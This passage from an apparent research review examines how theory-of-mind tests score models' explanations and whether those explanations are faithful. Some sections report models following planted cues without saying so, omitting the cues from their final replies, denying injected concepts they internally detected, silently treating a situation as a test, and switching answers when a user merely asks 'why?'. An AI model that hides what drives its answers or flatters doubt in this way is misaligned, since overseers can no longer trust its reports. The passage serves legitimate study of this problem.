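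Explaining an answer takes verbal skill as well as an understanding of minds. Children with better verbal ability generally scored higher, so White and colleagues adjusted for it before comparing autistic children with others. The autistic children still did worse, particularly on the stories about mental states. Language models, however, write fluently about thoughts and feelings, so the worry is that they could score well without understanding them. A model might write "it's a white lie", and earn two points, because that phrase so often accompanies stories about unwanted presents and ugly hats.

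A score of two points can also mean different things on different scales. *What Do You Have in Mind?* describes a scale on which a complete answer must mention both thoughts and feelings, so "to spare her feelings" might earn only one point. Testers often ask a comprehension question, such as whether what the character said was true, before asking why the character said it. *Promoting Mentalizing in Pupils by Acting on Teachers* gives one point for each comprehension question and up to two for the justification.

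### Eleven models and 37 children

*Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2023) compared 11 models with children on questions that asked for both an answer and an explanation. For each Sally-Anne or Strange Stories item, a right answer earned one point. Two experts agreed on a score for the explanation: 0 if it was missing, irrelevant or wrong, 1 if it was partly appropriate, and 2 if it fully explained what the character did or said. The researchers divided the total by three, so a right answer with no explanation scored 0.33.

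For the Sally-Anne items, the follow-up prompt included the model's own answer, followed by "Why?". For the Strange Stories, the prompt included a separate question about why the character had spoken as she did, but not the model's earlier answer. The model's reply was therefore more a second answer about the same story than a justification of the first.

Seven of the models had been trained to follow instructions. The other four, called base models, had been trained only to continue text, and their answers were often off topic. Van Duijn and colleagues therefore inserted the correct Sally-Anne answer before asking these models why. A base model could earn two of the three points without answering correctly itself.

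The researchers compared the models with 37 children aged seven and eight on these two tests. Most of the larger models did better than the children on first-order Sally-Anne stories. Only GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also did better on second-order ones, and both fell well below the children when the researchers wrote a completely new second-order story. GPT-4 was close to perfect on the Strange Stories, and the larger models' scores barely changed on new stories. Another 36 children, aged nine and ten, took a third test, which had true-or-false questions about nested beliefs and did not require explanations. Only GPT-4 generally outscored them.

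Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that most of the models did worse than the children, but the largest instruction-trained models did better. These results date from spring 2023, and de Haan and colleagues found that newer models score close to the maximum on the same tests.

The children scored surprisingly low, averaging 0.45 on first-order stories, which most children pass by the age of five, and 0.225 on second-order ones. An average of 0.45, or 1.35 points out of three, could mean that all the children answered correctly but averaged only 0.35 out of two for their explanations, or that fewer than half answered correctly and explained their answers perfectly while the rest scored zero. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that the children had to read the stories on a screen and type their replies, and that asking for reasons makes the test harder. GPT-4 may therefore lead partly because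 it writes fuller explanations than seven-year-olds do. Separate averages for answers and explanations would help to settle this.

### Right answers with wrong reasons

Explanations can also reveal that a right answer rests on a mistake. Holterman and van Deemter (2023), in *Does ChatGPT have Theory of Mind?*, tested two versions of ChatGPT on six problems about biases in human judgment, rather than on false-belief stories. The models had to predict what a person would do or think. In one problem, a roommate offers Tom a coin toss in which he will either lose $200 or win $250. On average he would gain

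0.5 × $250 − 0.5 × $200 = $25.

Most people dislike losses enough to refuse such a bet, so the right answer is that Tom declines. ChatGPT gave that answer, but only after miscalculating that the bet would lose him money on average. For a similar bet offered to a woman named Julia, it correctly calculated that she would gain on average, but it ignored people's dislike of losses and gave the wrong answer. Scoring only the answers would favor the reply about Tom, despite its arithmetic mistake.

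ChatGPT-4 answered 224 of 270 trials correctly (83%). ChatGPT-3 answered 147 correctly (54%), which is not significantly better than guessing. However, the 270 trials consist of only 30 prompts, each repeated nine times. ChatGPT-4 got 26 of the prompts either right every time or wrong every time, so the repeats add little information. The detailed results also contain small errors. They add up to 225 correct answers for ChatGPT-4 rather than 224, and list every reply about Julia's bet as correct, although the paper prints an incorrect one.

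Holterman and van Deemter say in their abstract that right answers "often" rested on false assumptions or invalid reasoning. They give examples but no count, so their study shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

Ma, Gao and Xu (2023), in *ToMChallenges*, counted some kinds of mistake. They wrote 30 Sally-Anne stories and 30 stories about containers with misleading labels, and asked three OpenAI models six questions about each. They did not ask "why?", but two of their six formats let the models answer freely. They marked these free answers correct only if they were right and a reader could infer everything else in them from the story.

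GPT-4 made 89 classifiable errors in 720 of these free answers, and a plain accuracy score would treat them all alike. In 33 of them, it credited a character with knowledge she did not have, as young children do. In 45, it declined to infer what the character believed, much as it did with the faux pas stories. In the other 11, it contradicted the story or made something up. One model's reply, for instance, mentioned a note in a backpack when the story had no note.

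A model's reasons can also show that the answer key is wrong. In one example from Ma and colleagues, a bag labelled "plate" contains a vest. The question is what Juanita would expect to find in the bag "after Juanita opened the bag", and the answer key says a plate. But by then she has presumably seen the vest. A model that answered "a vest, because she has looked inside" would lose the point for a sensible reading of the question.

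### A hundred answers

A grader therefore has to check separately whether the answer is right, whether the explanation supports it, and whether the explanation describes the story accurately. Answer-explanation agreement means only that the explanation, if true, would support the answer. The table shows 100 made-up answers to Sally-Anne stories in which the right answer is always "the basket".

| Answer | Example of an explanation | What the explanation does | Number |
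|---|---|---|---|
| Basket | She didn't see Anne move the marble | Supports the answer and fits the story | 60 |
| Basket | Anne told her it was still there | Supports the answer but invents a fact | 12 |
| Basket | She saw Anne put it in the box | Points to the box | 8 |
| Box | She saw Anne put it in the box | Supports the wrong answer | 15 |
| Box | She thinks it's where she left it | Points to the basket | 5 |

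The model's accuracy is 80%. Its answer-explanation agreement is 87%, because the explanation supports the answer in 60 + 12 + 15 cases. But the model gives a right answer with a sound reason in only 60% of cases.

Agreement is higher than accuracy here because a wrong answer can have an explanation that fits it. If the model had also justified the remaining five wrong answers by inventing something that Sally saw, agreement would have risen to 92% without any improvement in its understanding of Sally. A model that was always wrong but always gave a matching explanation would score 100% on agreement. Agreement is therefore hard to interpret without accuracy, and it helps to report agreement separately for right and wrong answers (90% and 75% in this example).

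When the answer and the explanation conflict, the score also depends on which one the grader uses. If a grader went by the explanation for all 100 replies, as Strachan and colleagues did with contradictory replies about irony, the model would score 77%, because 77 of the explanations (60 + 12 + 5) point to the basket.

A combined score loses most of this detail. Suppose graders use van Duijn and colleagues' scale, giving two points for a reason that fits the story and leads to the basket, one for a reason with an invented fact, and none for the rest. The model then earns 222 of 300 points, or 74%. Another model could get the same score with 74 perfect replies and 26 completely wrong ones. The first model would be right more often, but the second would never give a bad reason for a right answer.

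Even the 60 sound explanations need not be faithful.

### How "why?" can change the answer

In a story by de Haan and colleagues, Jake puts children's toys in a shoe box, closes it and writes a label. He then looks at the box and reads "nike shoes". The researchers asked Claude, with its reasoning mode switched off, what Jake believes the box contains. Claude answered Nike shoes and explained, without being asked, that the label would override Jake's memory of what he had put inside.

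The researchers then asked "Why?". Claude replied, "You're right to question this!" and changed its answer to toys, explaining that Jake had just packed the box and written the misleading label himself. A grader who compared the first answer with the first explanation would record agreement, but one who compared it with the second explanation would record a contradiction.

De Haan and colleagues say they used the same scoring as van Duijn and colleagues, but they gave the answer and explanation a single combined score of 0, 1 or 2. A model also earned one point if it changed its answer and properly explained why, which gave Claude 0.5 for the shoe box. Claude would have scored 0 if only its first answer counted. On van Duijn and colleagues' scale, it could have earned no points for the answer and two for the second explanation, or 0.67.

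Under de Haan and colleagues' written rule, a model can earn one point, or a score of 0.5, by correcting a wrong answer, abandoning a right one or giving a reason that is nearly right. On the 14 questions about altered stories, this version of Claude got four full scores, six half scores and four zeros, an average of 50%. If all six half scores were corrections, its first answers were right only 29% of the time. If the only correction was on the shoe box question and the other five half scores went to right answers with imperfect reasons, the figure would be 64%.

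De Haan and colleagues interpret the shoe-box exchange as a sign that the model could solve the problem but did not reliably find the solution. That is plausible, because its second explanation uses the right facts. But asking "why?" also gave the model another attempt, and GPT-4 corrected about half of its misses on an older set of stories when researchers simply repeated the question. The question may also have been a hint, since people often ask "why?" when they doubt an answer. Claude had already given a reason, so it could easily have taken "why?" to mean that its reason was not good enough. When there are only two plausible answers, a model that switches whenever someone seems doubtful will correct every wrong answer and abandon every right one, without considering what Jake believes.

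A tester can detect this by asking "why?" after right answers as well as wrong ones and counting the changes in each direction. Suppose a model gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and when asked "why?" it changes 10% of the right answers to wrong ones and corrects 40% of the wrong ones. It loses eight right answers and gains eight, so its accuracy is still 80% even though 16 answers have changed.

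Testers who work with children try to avoid giving such hints. The scoring guide *ToM Stories*, from TEDS, a long-running British study of twins, allows them only to ask the child to clarify the first response, for example with "Can you tell me more about that?" This wording might work better with models than a bare "why?", though a model could take it as doubt too. Whatever the wording, testers can score accuracy on the first answer and record any later change separately.

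### Reasons before the answer

If a model is asked for its reasons before it answers, the request cannot come across as a comment on its answer. In one format used by Ma and colleagues, models reasoned step by step before judging two statements true or false. The table shows average accuracy with and without the reasoning.

| Model | Sally-Anne, no reasoning | Sally-Anne, reasoning first | Labels, no reasoning | Labels, reasoning first |
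|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 99% | 92% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 65% | 57% | 46% | 34% |
| text-davinci-003 | 50% | 50% | 33% | 44% |

Reasoning before answering helped in only one of the six comparisons. The models were from 2023, and Ma and colleagues limited each reply to 100 tokens (words or parts of words), which may have cut some of the reasoning short.

Whether a model explains before or after it answers also affects agreement. If it first writes that Sally saw the marble move, it will probably answer "the box", and the false statement will lower its accuracy but not its agreement. If it answers first, its explanation can either support that answer or reach a different one, as Claude's did. Agreement rates from the two orders are therefore not directly comparable.

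Giving half points for changing an answer raises a similar problem. On the altered stories, de Haan and colleagues asked Claude "why?" only when its reasoning mode was off. With reasoning mode on, Claude could correct itself before answering and earn full marks, but it had no chance to change its answer afterward.

### Agreement between graders

Someone still has to judge whether an explanation is good enough, and people mostly agree. White and colleagues had a second person score the Strange Stories without knowing which participants were autistic. The two sets of scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean they were identical. Of the tests Strachan and colleagues scored, graders disagreed most on the Strange Stories, but they still gave the same score over 88% of the time. Van Duijn and colleagues report only the scores their two experts settled on together, so it's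 unclear how often the experts disagreed at first.

A high percentage can be misleading when most replies are good. If two graders each gave full marks to a random 80% of replies and no marks to the rest, they would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In this example, 88% agreement gives a kappa of (0.88 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.63. *Promoting Mentalizing in Pupils by Acting on Teachers* reports a kappa of 0.89 for pupils' answers to the Strange Stories, so graders can agree much more often than they would by chance. This is harder to show with a model like GPT-4, because nearly all of its explanations deserve full marks.

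Ma and colleagues also had GPT-4 mark free-form answers as correct or incorrect, after giving it an outline of the two kinds of story and instructions for working out the right answers. It matched the human grades for every reply in the question-and-answer format. When models had to complete a passage, it matched 95.7% of the human grades for Sally-Anne stories and 91.4% for the stories about labels. If those figures cover the replies of all three models, a grader that marked everything correct would have matched about 85% and 82%, so GPT-4 did only about 10 percentage points better.

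Those results may not apply to explanations. GPT-4 was checking replies against an outline that fitted every story, whereas a grader of the Strange Stories has to decide whether "to save his army's tanks" is a complete reason. GPT-4 also graded its own replies as well as other models', and it might accept a false assumption that it would have made itself. The choice of grader can also matter a lot, as it did for Bawatneh and colleagues' lists of beliefs. Before relying on a model to grade explanations, a tester could have it grade a set that people have already scored, including many right answers with bad reasons.

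## Testing whether an explanation reflects what produced the answer

A grader can judge whether a reason fits the story and supports the answer, but not whether the model used that reason. When asked what Sam thinks is in a popcorn bag labelled "chocolate", a model might answer "chocolate" only because the word on the label is the usual answer in such stories. It could still earn full marks for explaining that Sam can't see inside.

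When a model explains itself after answering, it writes the explanation as it writes any other text, by continuing the text so far, which now includes its answer. The explanation may not reflect what produced that answer, and people can't tell whether it does just by reading it carefully. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, point out that a human judge would have to know how billions of parameters interact to produce one answer, which nobody does.

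Researchers instead change something and check whether the answer changes as the explanation implies it should. They have mostly done this with general-knowledge, exam and medical questions. None of the faithfulness experiments below used false-belief stories, so drawing conclusions about theory of mind from them requires extrapolating from other tasks.

### Predicting answers to changed stories

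*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations for counterfactual simulatability, meaning whether a reader can use an explanation to predict the model's answers to changed versions of the question. For example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that pork belly is not hard to find. The explanation was sensible, but it misled the reader about how GPT-4 would answer a closely related question.

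The same test works on a false-belief story. Suppose a model answers that Sam thinks the bag holds chocolate, and explains, "She can't see inside, so she goes by the label." The tester writes ten changed versions of the story. A judge reads the original story, the answer and the explanation, and notes what the explanation implies for each changed version. The tester then gives the model each changed version in a separate session. Four of the ten might look like this (the model's answers are made up).

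| Change to the story | What the explanation implies | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent, as in Ullman's alteration | Popcorn | Chocolate |
| Sam opens the bag and looks inside | Popcorn | Popcorn |
| The label reads "pretzels" | Pretzels | Pretzels |
| A friend has told Sam what is inside | Nothing definite | Not counted |

If the explanation settles eight of the ten stories, and the model answers six of those eight as predicted, then

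precision = answers that match the prediction / stories the explanation settles = 6/8 = 75%.

The other two stories don't count because the explanation didn't imply an answer to them. Still, a single explanation gives only weak evidence. If each story had two possible answers, a judge who tossed a coin would predict at least six out of eight correctly about one time in seven.

An explanation can also score well by being narrow. "Sam can't see through this particular paper bag" lets a reader predict the model's answers to only a few changed stories, and those few will resemble each other. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured generality, which is one minus the average similarity between the questions whose answers a reader can predict from the explanation. They found almost no correlation between generality and precision, so a tester needs to measure both.

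The test is whether the explanation predicts the model's answers, right or wrong. If a model explains that people always trust a label over what they can see, and then answers "chocolate" for the transparent bag, it is wrong about Sam, but its explanation predicted that answer.

Background knowledge is harder to deal with. Chen and colleagues told judges to follow the explanation wherever it applied and to fill any gaps with ordinary human knowledge. If a model's explanation says that omnivores can use chopsticks, judges should predict that it will answer "yes" for pigs, even though the model may lack the information that pigs are omnivores. The transparent bag test has the same weakness. Pi and colleagues found that GPT-4 often failed to infer that someone who looks at a clear container recognises what is in it. Such a model could fail to answer as predicted even if "she can't see inside"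 accurately explained its first answer. The story in which Sam opens the bag and looks is a fairer test because the model has less to infer.

Chen and colleagues had two models answer multi-step yes-or-no factual questions and choose which of two replies people would prefer. The table shows precision for explanations written before and after the answer.

| Model | Factual, before | Factual, after | Preferences, before | Preferences, after |
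|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 77% | 77% | 86% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 84% | 93% | 92% |

The researchers had expected explanations written before the answer to do better, since the model can use them when answering, but they found no clear difference. To check that the measure could detect a bad explanation, they made a model explain the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%. The human judgments were fairly noisy, with a kappa between judges of about 0.5 on the factual questions and 0.27 on the preferences. For the preferences, the researchers used GPT-4 as the judge instead.

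Precision had almost no correlation with how good people thought an explanation was (0.01), while different people's ratings of the same explanations correlated at 0.39. If this also holds for false-belief stories, full marks on a Strange Stories scale would be very weak evidence that the model gave its real reasons.

### How much the explanation adds

A precision of 80% sounds respectable, but a reader might predict a model's answers nearly as well without the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore had other models make each prediction twice, once with the explanation and once without. They divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

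normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

In the popcorn example, suppose a reader correctly predicts five of the eight answers without the explanation and six with it. Accuracy rises from 62.5% to 75%, and the normalised gain is 12.5/37.5, or one third.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. The models judged, for instance, whether a patient had heart disease, whether an employee would soon leave, or whom a car should hit in an unavoidable crash. The second question in each pair usually changed one or two details of the first. Every model's explanations helped predict its answer to the second question, improving accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible gain.

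The researchers also counted an explanation as highly misleading if all five predicting models got the answer wrong after reading it. The rate was about 15% for the smallest model and 6% to 9% for the leading ones. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. But when the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

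This measure would be hard to use on ordinary false-belief stories, because current models nearly always get them right. A reader can predict the model's answers just by choosing the correct one each time, so an explanation can barely improve those predictions, and Mayne and colleagues warn that the measure becomes unstable in that situation. A tester would need stories that the model sometimes gets wrong. The transfer stories with transparent containers would work, since de Haan and colleagues found that even most reasoning models got them wrong.

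### Planting a cause

A tester can add a cue to the prompt and see whether it changes the model's answer. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023, using cues such as a suggested answer or worked examples in which the right option was always "A". If the answer changes to the one the cue favours, the cue made a difference, and a faithful explanation should mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the models often followed the cues without mentioning them on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

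Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the method to two reasoning models, adding six kinds of cue to multiple-choice exam questions. According to Young, when a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions from the same two exams, MMLU and the graduate-level GPQA. Each model answered every question without a cue and then with each of six cues pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases involving the five written cues, the model switched to the wrong answer the cue favoured. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the chain of thought depended on the cue. In a second scoring method, a program searched for telltale phrases such as "the professor believes", and three models judged only the cases it didn't catch.

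| Cue | Acknowledged, judged by Claude | Acknowledged, phrase search first |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 36% | 69% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 54% | 97% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 70% | 60% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 78% | 81% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 79% | 88% |
| All five | 70% | 83% |

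The gap is probably largest for the professor because a model can mention the professor in its chain of thought and then give other reasons for its answer. The phrase search counts that as acknowledgment, whereas Claude was told to look for reasoning that relied on the cue. Rates also varied between models, from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's study, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit cues, a possible update to the model and a looser standard for acknowledgment. These percentages therefore can't be used as general estimates of how honest a model's reasoning is, especially on belief questions, which neither study included.

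The result also depends on which text the tester reads. In Young's study, a keyword search found the cue in about 88% of chains of thought but only 29% of final replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgment, but the prompt asked them to select exactly one answer, so some replies may have omitted the cue simply because they were short. Either way, the gap is a problem for comparisons like the one by de Haan and colleagues, who had to score displayed reasoning for some models and a later explanation for GPT-5.

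### Missing reasons and false reasons

An explanation that leaves out a cue may be incomplete rather than false. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that a short text can't list everything that influenced an answer. They tested three small open-weight models on science and general-knowledge questions. When a cue changed the answer, at least 80% of the chains of thought failed to mention it, but many of the same chains passed other tests of faithfulness. For one Llama model, replacing the chain with three dots changed the answer in up to 60% of these cases, so the answer depended on the reasoning there.

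A cue can also affect the answer through reasoning that never mentions it. If a prompt says that a professor favours an answer, a model may produce facts that support that answer and then rely on them. Zaman and Srivastava found evidence that unmentioned cues partly work this way. In such cases the chain of thought is a cause of the answer, but it doesn't show why the model included those facts and left out others.

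Their other argument is less convincing. They generated many chains of thought for each question and checked whether at least one mentioned the cue. When the cue was the professor's opinion, 16 attempts by Google's small Gemma 3 model included at least one mention almost 90% of the time. They take the increase with more attempts as a sign that the missing mentions were mostly due to compression. But 16 independent attempts would reach that rate even if each chain had only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.89. A user who reads one chain would still usually see no mention of the professor. For cues hidden in data tags or marked with black squares, extra attempts hardly raised the rate.

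A tester could easily add a planted cue to a false-belief story, such as "a psychologist thinks the answer is popcorn" before the story about Sam, and check whether a model that switches to "popcorn" mentions the psychologist. The materials for *Jev-ToM* include something similar. They give a reason for every answer option, with the reasons for wrong options based on plausible but mistaken inferences, and include some neutral filler text for comparison. A tester can use them to see whether a bad reason changes the model's answer, and could then check whether the model's explanation mentions that reason.

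Many of the stories already contain a more natural cue, the word "thinks", which Kouwenhoven and colleagues showed pushes several open-weight models towards the false-belief answer. A tester could ask about the same story with "thinks" and with "goes to get", pick out the cases where the answer changes, and ask the model to explain. An explanation that mentions only what the character saw would leave out the wording, even though changing it had changed the answer.

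Models may be especially unlikely to mention cues that help them. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, tested on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 95% of harmful cues but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Familiarity with the Sally-Anne plot is a helpful cue on the standard story, and testers can't remove the plot from a model's training text to see what changes.

### Interfering with the reasoning

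A chain of thought comes before the answer, so a tester can alter it and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports this test on a 175-billion-parameter model with eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The researchers cut each chain of thought short after each sentence in turn, and also removed it entirely, asking for an answer each time.

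In another experiment, a second model put a mistake into one sentence of the first model's reasoning, and the first model continued from there. One question concerned a country where 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The first model had correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. After the second model changed 24% to 20%, the first model got 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so it was evidently using the written reasoning to reach its answer.

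The table shows five of the eight sets. The middle columns give the approximate share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut the chain or added a mistake.

| Questions | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
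| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 11% | 20% | 59% | 63% |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 7% | 15% | 82% | 84% |
| Easier school science (ARC Easy) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

On the easier science questions, the model nearly always gave the same answer before it wrote any reasoning. On algebra, reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On the logic questions, reasoning often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy, so it isn't enough to check whether reasoning raises accuracy.

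Lanham and colleagues ruled out two other ways a chain of thought might help without reporting the real reasoning. Replacing it with rows of dots did not raise accuracy, so the benefit didn't come just from extra computation before the answer. Having another model reword it made little difference, so the benefit didn't depend on information hidden in the exact phrasing.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that how much a model's reasoning affects its answer depends on the difficulty of the task. If this holds for belief questions, a strong model's reasoning may contribute little to its answer about an ordinary Sally-Anne story but a lot to its answer about a fourth-order belief. Faithfulness results from easy stories may therefore not apply to hard ones.

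Reasoning can be accurate even if it makes no difference to the answer. A model might settle on "the basket" at once because Sally did not see the move, and then write exactly that. Cutting the text would not change the answer. Lanham and colleagues accept this, and treat each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure rather than as proof of faithfulness.

Adding mistakes gives results that are particularly hard to interpret with false-belief stories. Suppose a tester changes a line of the model's reasoning to "Sally saw Anne move the marble", and the model still answers "the basket". It may have ignored its reasoning, or it may have gone back to the story and noticed that the line was false. A careful reader would check the story too, but in this test it would count against the model. Cutting the reasoning short avoids this problem because it adds nothing false.

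### Consistent outputs and inner workings

Parcalabescu and Frank object that all of these tests compare outputs with other outputs. In their view, the tests measure self-consistency, which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model could use one process to choose its answers and another to write its explanations, and still produce answers and explanations that are consistent with each other.

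In the popcorn story, a model could follow a simple rule: if the text says that someone has looked inside or can see through the container, name the real contents; otherwise, name whatever the label says. With this rule, it could answer all eight predictable stories as expected and score 100% precision. Yet if it explained its answer by saying that Sam believes the bag holds chocolate, nothing in the rule would correspond to that belief.

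Parcalabescu and Frank checked whether the tests at least agree with each other by running eight of them, including one of their own, on 11 models and five tasks. None of the tasks involved false beliefs. The table shows, for five of the tests, the share of cases that counted as faithful when the models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

| Test | Llama 2 (7B) | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
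| Add a cue | 1% | 100% |
| Cut the reasoning short | 53% | 0% |
| Replace the reasoning with dots | 57% | 0% |
| Add a mistake | 58% | 0% |
| Reword the reasoning | 47% | 100% |

GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, hardly reacts to any of these changes. It therefore gets perfect scores when the test rewards ignoring a cue or a rewording, and zeros when the test penalises ignoring a mistake in its own reasoning. Stronger models also get conflicting scores, though the conflict is less extreme. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares three criteria and finds that any two of them can rank the same explanations differently.

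Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, estimates how much each word of the input contributed to the answer, does the same for the explanation, and compares the two patterns. It doesn't require rewording the question or having a judge read the explanation. If the answer "chocolate" depended mostly on the word on the label, while the explanation depended mostly on the sentence about not seeing inside, the score would be low. Scores range from −1 to 1, and most models in their comparison scored between −0.2 and 0.25. They say that CC-SHAP also measures only self-consistency, though it comes closer to the model's workings.

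*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) replies that if changing part of the input changes the model's output, a tester has learned something about how the model reached its answer, because the answer depended on that part. The tester can then check whether the explanation reflects that dependence. The paper adds that looking inside a model isn't guaranteed to work either, since one well-known method for finding what models know turned out to pick up unrelated features.

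Other researchers still use these tests but make weaker claims about what they show. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, accepts the objection and uses the term "behavioral faithfulness". A model predicts how it would answer if an image were removed or added, and the researchers then make that change and check the prediction.

Which side is right depends on what the explanation implies. "Because she can't see inside" implies that the answer depended on a fact in the story, which a tester can check by changing that fact. "Because she believes it's chocolate" also implies that the model worked out her belief on the way to its answer. Changing the story can show that this second explanation is misleading but can't confirm it, because two models could respond identically to every changed story even if only one of them worked out a belief.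 Similarly, two programs can output the same products even if one multiplies and the other looks up the results in a table.

Some researchers have started to combine the approaches. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts reasoning steps and tracks the model's internal states as it answers questions on syntax, logic and arithmetic. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a system to translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Some translations suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 internally represented its situation as a test, though it never wrote this. The translations can be wrong too, because training rewards them for containing enough information to reconstruct the activity, whether or not they are faithful. For belief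 tasks, *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* provides evidence from activations.

### Whether models can observe their own workings

A model would need some access to what produced its answer to explain that answer faithfully afterward. Without that access, it could only infer a likely reason from the story and its answer, as an outsider would. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) describes how researchers have begun to test for this access by planting a "thought" in a model's internal activity.

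In a method from Jack Lindsey at Anthropic, a researcher records the pattern of a model's internal activity that goes with a concept, adds that pattern to the model's activity while it processes unrelated text, and asks whether it notices anything. Because the researcher chose the concept, the right answer is known. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) found that models could sometimes detect and name the added concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, but Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

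Space Daily's *Researchers slipped a single word, 'bread'* (2026) reports that Claude Opus detected the added concept only about one time in five, even under conditions designed to reveal it. The model gave no false alarms in 100 trials where the researchers had added nothing. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, so the detections are very unlikely to be lucky guesses.

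A model can deny detecting something even when its internal activity shows that it did. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, added concepts to the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model denied that anything had happened, but its middle layers carried clear signs of detection, which faded in the last layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work in such models, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. An unhelpful reply to "why?" might similarly depend on how the tester asked.

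Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that these experiments demonstrate introspection. They argue that a valid test must be impossible to pass using the input alone and must distinguish a model that represents its own state from one that merely reacts to it. In one earlier experiment, models had to predict labels derived from their own internal states, but simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well. In other experiments, models couldn't reliably tell whether their internal activity or the text had been changed, so they may have noticed only that something was odd.

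Most explanations of false-belief answers would fail the first of these requirements. Anyone who has read the story can write that Sam can't see inside the bag, so a model can write it without access to its own workings.

Mayne and colleagues' results are better evidence of self-knowledge. They compared each model's explanations with ones written by other models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its answers to changed questions, even when the other model was stronger. But the model could produce such explanations without looking back at what it did. If it considered the question again while writing the explanation, the same tendencies would shape both the explanation and its answers to the changed questions. Similarly, a person who has forgotten why they chose a restaurant can often guess the reason better than a stranger can, because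 they still have the same tastes.

In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated the experiments with added concepts on a wide range of models and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. Shiller concludes that the results are "fairly messy" and that other factors can account for much of what looks like self-knowledge. Outsiders can't run these experiments on the leading commercial models, so Shiller thinks it is up to the companies to show that theirs are different.

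Noticing the concept of bread is also very different from explaining why one answered that Sally will look in the basket. Kouwenhoven and colleagues changed a model's answers to belief questions by adding the activity associated with the word "thinks". A tester could do the same and then ask the model why it gave its answer, which would be a closer test of its explanations. If the model cited only what the character had seen, its explanation would have left out a cause. If it reported an unusual pull towards one answer, that would be some evidence that it has access to its own states.

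## Whether longer reasoning helps, and what the reasoning text shows

Before answering, a reasoning model can work out what each character saw, which should help with questions about beliefs. Two studies from early 2026 reached different conclusions about whether it does. De Haan and colleagues found that reasoning models were nearly perfect on the classic tests and did better on altered stories. Gong, Li and colleagues, in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, found no consistent advantage, and on the hardest questions longer reasoning was associated with lower scores.

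### Claude with and without thinking

De Haan and colleagues tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and Claude, starting with a repeat of van Duijn and colleagues' tests. Every model got full marks on the first-order Sally-Anne stories, and only Grok-3-mini lost marks on the second-order ones. GPT-5 also got full marks on the Strange Stories. Claude was the only model whose thinking the researchers could switch off. Doing so didn't change its average on the Strange Stories, but lowered its score from 100% to 92% on a test of nested beliefs and memory for a story.

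The altered stories separated the models better. De Haan and colleagues wrote new altered stories because Ullman's had been public since 2023. They report scores for seven kinds of change, with two questions each. The table gives average scores under their rubric, which allows half points.

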